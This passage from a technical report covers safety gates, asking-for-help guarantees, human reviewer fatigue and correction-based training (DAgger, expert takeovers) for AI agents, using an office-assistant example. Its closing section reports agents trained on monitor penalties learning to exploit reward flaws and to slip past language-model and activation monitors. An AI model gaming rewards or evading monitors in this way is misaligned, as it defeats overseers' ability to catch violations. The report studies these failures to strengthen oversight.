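4. If Q is below 0, the controller changes the action in small steps, each in the direction that raises Q fastest. It stops when Q reaches 0 or after ten steps.

Ahmed and Begum needed examples of failure to train Q, so they built a realistic simulation from 100 photographs and recorded about 500 runs per task in it, moving objects and adding noise. About 40% of these runs failed.

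The arm then had to pick up a piece of candy or put an object in a bowl, starting from altered positions. It succeeded in 20% to 25% of attempts without the controller. With the controller, it succeeded in all 200 simulated and 50 real attempts per task, and needed less than one recovery per attempt on average. Fifty successes out of fifty are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8% at 95% confidence. The results also apply only to objects within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their training positions, and Q's predictions were unreliable beyond that range.

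A comparison with other monitors suggests that recognising danger and correcting it are separate abilities. A classifier with the same network design as Q recognised unsafe states almost as well as Q did. But in 97% of those states, its score hardly changed when the action did, so it gave no direction for a correction, and only 7% of its corrections worked. Success was measured with another score of the same kind as Q, which probably favours TAIL-Safe, but this doesn't affect the finding that the classifier's score hardly changed with the action.

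Disagreement among five copies of the robot's policy identified unsafe states barely better than chance. When the robot failed in a familiar situation, the copies tended to choose the same wrong action. This supports combining novelty with a separate estimate of risk, as ThriftyDAgger does.

The office assistant's actions are text, so a controller can't improve them by small numerical steps. The assistant's recovery routine would have to be a short program written in advance. For instance, the program could suspend payments, save the drafts and report the interrupted step to the bookkeeper. It can be much simpler than the assistant, and the company can test it on many partly finished jobs.

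### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

The handover rules for robots have test results but no proven limit on the chance of catastrophe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove such a limit for an agent that can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. They define catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a vehicle crash.

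At every step, the agent receives a description of its situation and either acts or asks the mentor. If it asks, the mentor acts instead, and the agent learns what the mentor did. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. Multiplying these chances gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, even if the steps depend on each other. The agent never learns the chances, so it can't find out by trial and error which actions are dangerous.

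The guarantee rests on two main assumptions.

- *Similar situations call for similar actions.* If the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most L times the distance between the two situations. (L here is a constant, not the switching time.)
- *The mentor's behaviour is learnable.* The agent knows a set of possible policies that contains the mentor's. This set must be simple enough that an agent could learn from it in an ordinary problem where no mistake is permanent.

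The similarity assumption is not enough without learnability. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks at a shrinking share of steps is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. For example, suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and divide this range into 10,000 sections. In each section, a coin toss has decided which of two actions is safe. With L = 1, the wrong action carries an average risk of one in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. Elsewhere it has to guess and is wrong half the time. Over a million steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about one in 75,000.

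If both assumptions hold, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm avoids this. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. Most of the time it follows a policy drawn according to these weights, but it asks the mentor at a few random steps and whenever the mentor has never chosen the proposed action in a similar enough situation. Learning from the answers keeps the number of mistakes small, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one.

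As the number of steps T grows, the share of steps at which the agent asks the mentor shrinks towards zero, and so does the agent's added risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor. How fast they shrink depends on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and the added risk falls like T^(−1/(2n+1)).

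| Features | Steps | Share of steps with a question | Added risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 35% | 13% |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 500 | 86% | 74% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 72% | 52% |

The omitted factors can be large, so these figures show how the guarantee scales and don't predict any agent's performance. With ten features, even after a million steps, the agent asks most of the time and still has no useful bound. The office assistant would need many more than ten features. The result shows that an agent can in principle become both safe and independent, but it provides no practical limit for a 500-step job.

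The similarity assumption is also hard to meet in an office. Two payment orders that differ in one digit of the account number look almost identical, even though one pays a supplier and the other pays a stranger. The company would have to describe the situation in a way that places the two orders far apart. This is easy if the description includes whether the account is on the approved list, but the company has to think of every such distinction.

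The guarantee also compares the agent only with what the mentor would have done in the situations the agent actually reached. If the assistant's early misreading has already created a mess that the bookkeeper can't repair, later failures don't count against the assistant. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the slow damage an agent does by leading itself into bad situations.

### How much attention people have

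All these methods depend on the person who receives a request deciding well, but people who approve many requests tend to approve by habit. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code described earlier, the share of dangerous commands that paid testers caught fell to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

At that level, handing a decision to a person can be worse than blocking. Suppose a gate flags 90% of violations. If it blocks everything it flags, 10% of violations get through. If it hands them to a person who stops only 5% of the flagged violations, 95.5% get through. The testers' catch rate may have been low partly because dangerous commands were rare, and a person who receives only a few requests, marked as suspicious, may do much better. But the company can't assume that adding a person to a gate makes it safer.

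The false-block rate affects how seriously people can take the requests. Suppose the assistant proposes five violations in a 500-step job and the gate flags 90% of them.

| Acceptable actions flagged | Requests per job | Share of requests that concern a real violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6.5 | 69% |
| 5% | 29 | 15% |

With the less accurate gate, about six out of seven requests sent to the bookkeeper would be false alarms, and the bookkeeper would soon learn to expect them. A stricter threshold can therefore raise the overall miss rate, because it may flag fewer extra violations than a tired reviewer approves.

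A small experiment supports asking less often. Hoque and colleagues had ten people supervise three simulated robots under four rules for when a person steps in. Under three of the rules, they also played a card memory game whenever no robot needed them. Under the fourth, they watched the robots all the time and decided for themselves when to step in.

| Who decides when the person steps in | Takeovers | Tasks the robots completed | Card pairs found |
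|---|---|---|---|
| The person, watching all the time | 10.6 | 5.1 | no card game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

People who watched all three robots without distraction got less done than people who played cards and waited for well-chosen requests from ThriftyDAgger. They also reported more frustration and mental strain. However, participants steered the robots rather than approving or rejecting actions, so the study doesn't test whether they would have approved requests by habit. It does suggest that constant supervision is a poor use of attention when one person has to follow several agents.

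For the office, this favours letting the gate block clear violations of written rules by itself and calling the bookkeeper only when a person's judgement could change the outcome. The bookkeeper should then take over long enough to find the cause. If asked only to approve one payment to a March supplier, the bookkeeper may quickly say yes. Taking over the job gives them a chance to reread the original message and notice that the assistant swapped the months. The company can measure how well this works by planting a few harmless test violations among the requests and counting how many the bookkeeper catches.

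The system also needs a rule for when nobody answers. In the experiment with three robots, each robot could stand still until the person was free. Under ThriftyDAgger, a robot was idle for an average of about 26 of the session's 350 steps. The assistant can likewise hold its payments and continue only with drafts. But a payment may be due that evening, so the company has to decide beforehand whether a late payment is worse than a wrong one.

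## Training agents to recover

A gate stops harmful actions, but the agent remains just as likely to propose them in its next run. An office assistant that proposes about five forbidden payments per job will propose about five in the next job too, no matter how many the gate blocked. A refusal in the history may change what the agent does in the rest of that run, but it doesn't change the model.

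The company can train the model on corrections. A block alone shows only that an action was wrong. If the bookkeeper also supplies the right action, the company has a training example from a situation the assistant reached on its own.

### DAgger

The classic method for collecting such examples is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced together with their proof of the uTε bound.

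1. The expert does the task, and the developer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The current policy does the task, and its runs include whatever follows from its mistakes.
3. For every state in these runs, the expert names the action it would have taken. These answers don't affect the run.
4. The developer adds the labelled states to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
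5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 many times and keeps the policy that does best in a separate test.

Early policies make many mistakes that later ones won't, so the expert may take some of the actions in the first rounds. In Ross and colleagues' experiments, training often worked best without this help.

Suppose the assistant misreads the bookkeeper's message at step 9 and swaps the months. When the bookkeeper labels the run, they mark the right action at step 10 as rereading the message and correcting the note. The next policy then trains on a situation that the recordings of the bookkeeper did not contain.

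Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off a track floating in space. A simple controller that copied a human driver's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all alike and never showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger and one lap of new data per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, plain imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and its recordings never showed how to get free.

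### What DAgger guarantees

The guarantee comes from online learning, the theory of learners that must make a choice before they know how it will be scored. In each round of DAgger, the developer commits to a policy, which is then scored on the states it reaches in its own runs. A training method has *no regret* if its average score over many rounds approaches that of the single policy that, in hindsight, scores best on all the collected states.

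Let ε_N be the deviation rate of that best policy over N rounds. The policies from the N rounds, each measured on its own states, have an average deviation rate of at most ε_N plus a remainder that shrinks roughly like 1/N. At least one of them does as well as the average, so after about T rounds some policy has a deviation rate of at most about ε_N + 1/T on the states it reaches. By the uTε bound, about uT rounds are enough to limit the extra cost to uTε_N plus a constant.

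An added constant matters little when costs add up over 500 steps, but it makes the bound useless for run-level failure, whose total cost is at most 1. The remainder adds about uT/N to the bound on failure probability. To reduce this to one percentage point over 500 steps, the developer needs about 50,000 rounds if one mistake can ruin the run (u = 1), or 1,000 if a mistake adds at most two percentage points to the risk of failure (u = 0.02). These figures ignore constant and logarithmic factors and assume unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the proof requires on the order of T² rounds even for the weaker guarantee, although Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis could reduce this to roughly T.

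The guarantee also depends on the expert being able to label strange states. For example, a bookkeeper who opens a confused job at step 300 has to work out what has happened before naming the next action, and then do the same for hundreds of other steps. If the bookkeeper trusts the assistant's mistaken note, the assistant will learn from the labels to continue the mistake.

Some policy must also be able to fit the labels, or ε_N stays large in every round. The labels therefore can't come from a bookkeeper who relies on a remembered phone call. The proof also requires a no-regret training method, which Ross and colleagues obtain by assuming strongly convex losses. Neural network losses are not strongly convex, so DAgger is well motivated for language models but its guarantee is unproven for them.

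Finally, the company must tolerate mistakes while collecting data. The racing game puts a fallen kart back on the track, but a bank does not return a wrong payment. The assistant would have to practise with a simulated bank, or with a gate that stops irreversible actions. If the company will keep using the gate after training, practising with it also produces the states that the assistant will meet in use.

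### Weighting mistakes by their cost

DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert alike, which can lead it to learn a bad policy. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of driving near a cliff. A car that goes straight over the edge disagrees with the expert only once, because after that the expert would also go straight, having no other option.

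AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) trains on costs instead of agreement with the expert. The current policy runs until a randomly chosen step and tries an action there. The expert then finishes the task, and the developer records the total cost from that step on. The next policy learns to choose actions that keep this total low. Going over the cliff now has a very high cost because even the expert can't recover from it.

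As the number of rounds grows, the upper bound on the extra cost approaches T times the average amount by which the best available policy's actions raise the expert's cost-to-go above its minimum. The bound no longer includes recoverability, u, because the method measures the cost of each mistake directly. For the office assistant, measuring cost directly would keep thousands of clumsy drafts from outweighing a leaked price list, if the data include a leak.

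AggreVaTe gets only one example from each run to the end, while DAgger gets one from every step. Ross and Bagnell suggest starting with DAgger and refining the result with AggreVaTe. AggreVaTe can also fail if the expert is much more skilled than the learner can become. Suppose a short road runs between two cliffs and a longer road is safe. The expert drives the short road without trouble, so the expert's cost-to-go there is low and the learner chooses that road. If no policy available to the learner can drive it safely, the learner will eventually fall, although it could have managed the longer road.

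### Expert corrections for language-model agents

Labelling every step is tedious for a person, but a stronger language model can do it. Since late 2025, several groups have trained agents this way, with a smaller model as the student and a larger one as the expert or teacher.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, began by measuring how far two student models drifted from their teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they had learned to imitate in fixing software bugs. They turned each run's history into a list of numbers and compared the students' histories with the teacher's. The difference dipped briefly, rose sharply between turns 10 and 30, and kept growing afterwards. This is direct evidence of distribution shift in language-model agents, although it covers only ten tasks and a difference in history need not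 be an error.

In their training method, the student starts a task and the expert takes over at a random point within the first 30 turns. In one example, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found and fixed it. The developers keep only runs whose result passes the software's tests, remove runs with long repetitive stretches, and train the student only on the expert's part. They tested a 32-billion-parameter student on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues.

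| Further training of the 32-billion-parameter student | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 full expert runs and 961 corrections | 39.0% |
| 2,000 full expert runs and 961 corrections | 40.0% |
| The 40.0% mixture, with repetitive runs left in | 36.4% |
| The 40.0% mixture, with training on the student's part too | 31.8% |

The corrections helped more than additional full demonstrations did. The last row shows that training the model to copy its own mistakes can cancel the whole benefit. Training only on the student's own successful runs, which Lauffer and colleagues use as a stand-in for reinforcement learning, made this model much worse. They also note that DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply, because the expert determines which states the run reaches after the switch.

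Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stay closer to the original. At each turn, either the student or the teacher is randomly chosen to act, and the teacher is chosen less often in later rounds. The teacher labels every turn, whoever acted. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher had 30 billion. The table gives their results on 466 of the SWE-bench Verified issues.

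| Training method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Plain imitation of the teacher | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and makes the actions in the better ones more likely. In on-policy distillation, the student acts alone, and training moves its word-by-word probabilities towards the teacher's. The comparison with reinforcement learning is weak because GRPO trained on 293 tasks, while the other methods drew on 2,338. Li and colleagues call the fifth method "AggreVaTe-style", but it borrows only the order in which the student and teacher take control and doesn't weight mistakes by how much they worsen the outcome.

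They also measured how much the 4-billion-parameter student's choices differed from the teacher's on the student's own runs. Under plain imitation, the difference fell at first, then rose by about a quarter as training continued. Under DAgger, it fell to the same low point and stayed there. More demonstrations can therefore make an agent less like its teacher in the situations it reaches by itself, as the racing game suggested.

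*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* examines how long the teacher should stay in control after taking over from the student. On command-line tasks with an 8-billion-parameter student, three teacher steps per takeover scored 7.8 points higher than one step and raised teacher costs by 11%, possibly because a single action seldom shows a whole recovery. Letting the teacher finish the task brought no clear further gain. Three-step takeovers scored 5.4 points higher than the best result from full demonstrations alone and cost 83% less. On HotpotQA questions, the gain over full demonstrations was only half a point, at 20% lower cost.

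The same experiments include a fairer comparison on HotpotQA, in which two reinforcement-learning methods started from the same partly trained 3-billion-parameter student. They needed about five times as much computing as one-step takeovers to reach the same accuracy of 50.4%. However, the takeovers came from a single round, so the final agent never received corrections for new mistakes it might make after retraining. *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also has the teacher write single steps from the student's states.

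### Success after a mistake

Higher final scores do not show that an agent has learned to recover from mistakes, because it may be making fewer of them. To test recovery, researchers have to put the agent in a situation where a mistake has already happened.

He, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this in *PivotOPD* using ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which software can calculate the shortest route to finishing a task from any state. They call an action a *pivotal mistake* if it lengthens that route or makes the task impossible. Of 262 failed runs by three Qwen3 models, 155 contained at least one pivotal mistake, and the first typically came between turns 8 and 12 of the 30 allowed.

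They then replayed the 72 such runs by the 8-billion-parameter model, changed one thing and let the model continue.

| Change to the failed run | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| The model chooses again at the mistake | 7% |
| The software corrects the mistake | 59% |
| The mistake stays, and the software chooses the next two actions | 58% |

Two good actions after the mistake helped as much as preventing it. These mistakes did little lasting damage, but the agent almost never repaired them by itself. Given the second row, if a gate blocks an action and only asks this model for another, the model will probably make the same mistake again.

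Ordinary training with on-policy distillation cut the share of tasks that failed from 79% to 56%, but failures after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49% of tasks. The training made the original wrong action very unlikely but did not make the right one likely, and the models often failed in another way.

He et al. explain why reinforcement learning also has difficulty here. It can only reinforce actions that the agent tries, so the average push towards an action is proportional to the agent's current probability of choosing it. At every mistake they examined, the right action still had a probability below 1% after distillation. If that probability is 0.1%, the right action has about a 0.8% chance of appearing at least once in eight attempts, and if all eight attempts fail, GRPO has no better attempt to learn from.

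In their method, a teacher model reads each finished run, marks the turns where the student probably went wrong and names a better action for each. It also names the right action for the one or two turns after the mistake. The student receives the named action as a hint, writes its own reasoning leading to that action and then trains on that text with the hint removed. This lets the student practise recoveries it would rarely have found on its own. The method also uses reinforcement learning on the task's outcome alongside this training.

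To measure recovery directly, they put each trained model into the same 72 situations, just after the mistake, eight times each.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Recovered from the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 20.3% |
| Corrections at the mistake only | 45.8% |
| Corrections at the mistake and afterwards | 72.7% |

This is the clearest evidence that training can improve an agent's ability to recover. The improvement can barely show up in final scores. In a separate test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, adding the recovery steps raised overall success in ALFWorld by only 1.2 points, from 72.5% to 73.7%. An agent that rarely makes mistakes has little need to recover, so a company that wants to know how its agent behaves after a mistake has to test recovery separately.

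The method also did better than reinforcement learning alone. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it succeeded in 93.0% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 35.3% for GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the scores were 81.9% and 75.0%. When the same model served as both student and teacher, the ALFWorld score was about ten points lower, but still far above the untrained model's 21.3%. This matters for developers of the strongest models, who have no stronger model to use as a teacher.

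The recovery rates come from short household tasks in which most mistakes are easy to undo. An agent that has picked up a tomato instead of an egg can put it down again. The original model made these mistakes, and a trained agent may make different ones that are harder to repair. The method also improved results on SWE-bench Verified by 3.2 points, but for that test the developers corrected only the final action of failed runs and trained no recovery steps, so the gain does not measure recovery.

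For the office assistant, better recovery would reduce some risks and leave others unchanged. Suppose the assistant makes a repairable mistake in 20% of jobs and leaks confidential information in 1%. If it repairs 73% of the repairable mistakes instead of 20%, the share of jobs they ruin falls from 16% to about 5%, but leaks still ruin 1%.

### Training on the check's verdicts

To avoid the cost of an expert, a company could train the agent on the check's verdicts, for example by subtracting a penalty from its reward whenever the check flags an action. But an agent can avoid flags either by behaving well or by breaking the rules in ways the check misses, and the penalty doesn't distinguish between the two.

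Suppose the assistant proposes five violations per job and the gate misses 10% of them, so half a violation per job gets through on average. If training removes exactly the violations that the gate would have flagged, half a violation per job still gets through, but the gate's miss rate rises to 100% because only the violations it misses remain. If training instead replaces the flagged violations with others that the gate misses, all five get through. In both cases the gate logs no violations.

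Experiments have produced this kind of evasion. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) studied models that could earn reward by exploiting flaws in how their work was scored. Penalties from a language-model judge, or from a classifier that reads the model's internal activity, did not stop the exploitation, and the models learned behaviour that made the monitors less accurate. Simulated monitors that were less accurate overall but made uncorrelated errors worked better. A likely reason is that no style of misbehaviour reliably evades a monitor whose misses are random.

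Expert demonstrations of recovery avoid part of this problem because the agent learns to take the expert's action, not just to avoid a flag. When the bookkeeper labels a step, training corrects even a violation that the gate would miss, because it differs from what the bookkeeper would do. But if the company sends the bookkeeper only flagged steps, the violations that the gate misses never enter the training data. DAgger avoids this by having the expert label every step. A compromise that needs fewer labels is to add a random sample of the steps that the gate allowed to the flagged ones.

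A check can also influence training by selecting the demonstrations. Lauffer and colleagues kept only runs that passed the software's tests, but some of these runs contained long repetitive loops that the tests could not detect. The student learned from the loops, and leaving them in lowered its score by 3.6 points. The method of He and colleagues combines corrections with rewards for success, so an agent trained this way could still learn to exploit flaws in the measure of success.

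The company should therefore reserve at least one check for measurement and never use it in training, either as a penalty or as a filter. It also has to measure the gate's miss rate again after training, as after any change of agent, even if the agent has genuinely improved. An agent that has stopped making obvious mistakes makes mostly subtle ones, which are harder for the gate to catch, so the miss rate can rise even as fewer violations get through.
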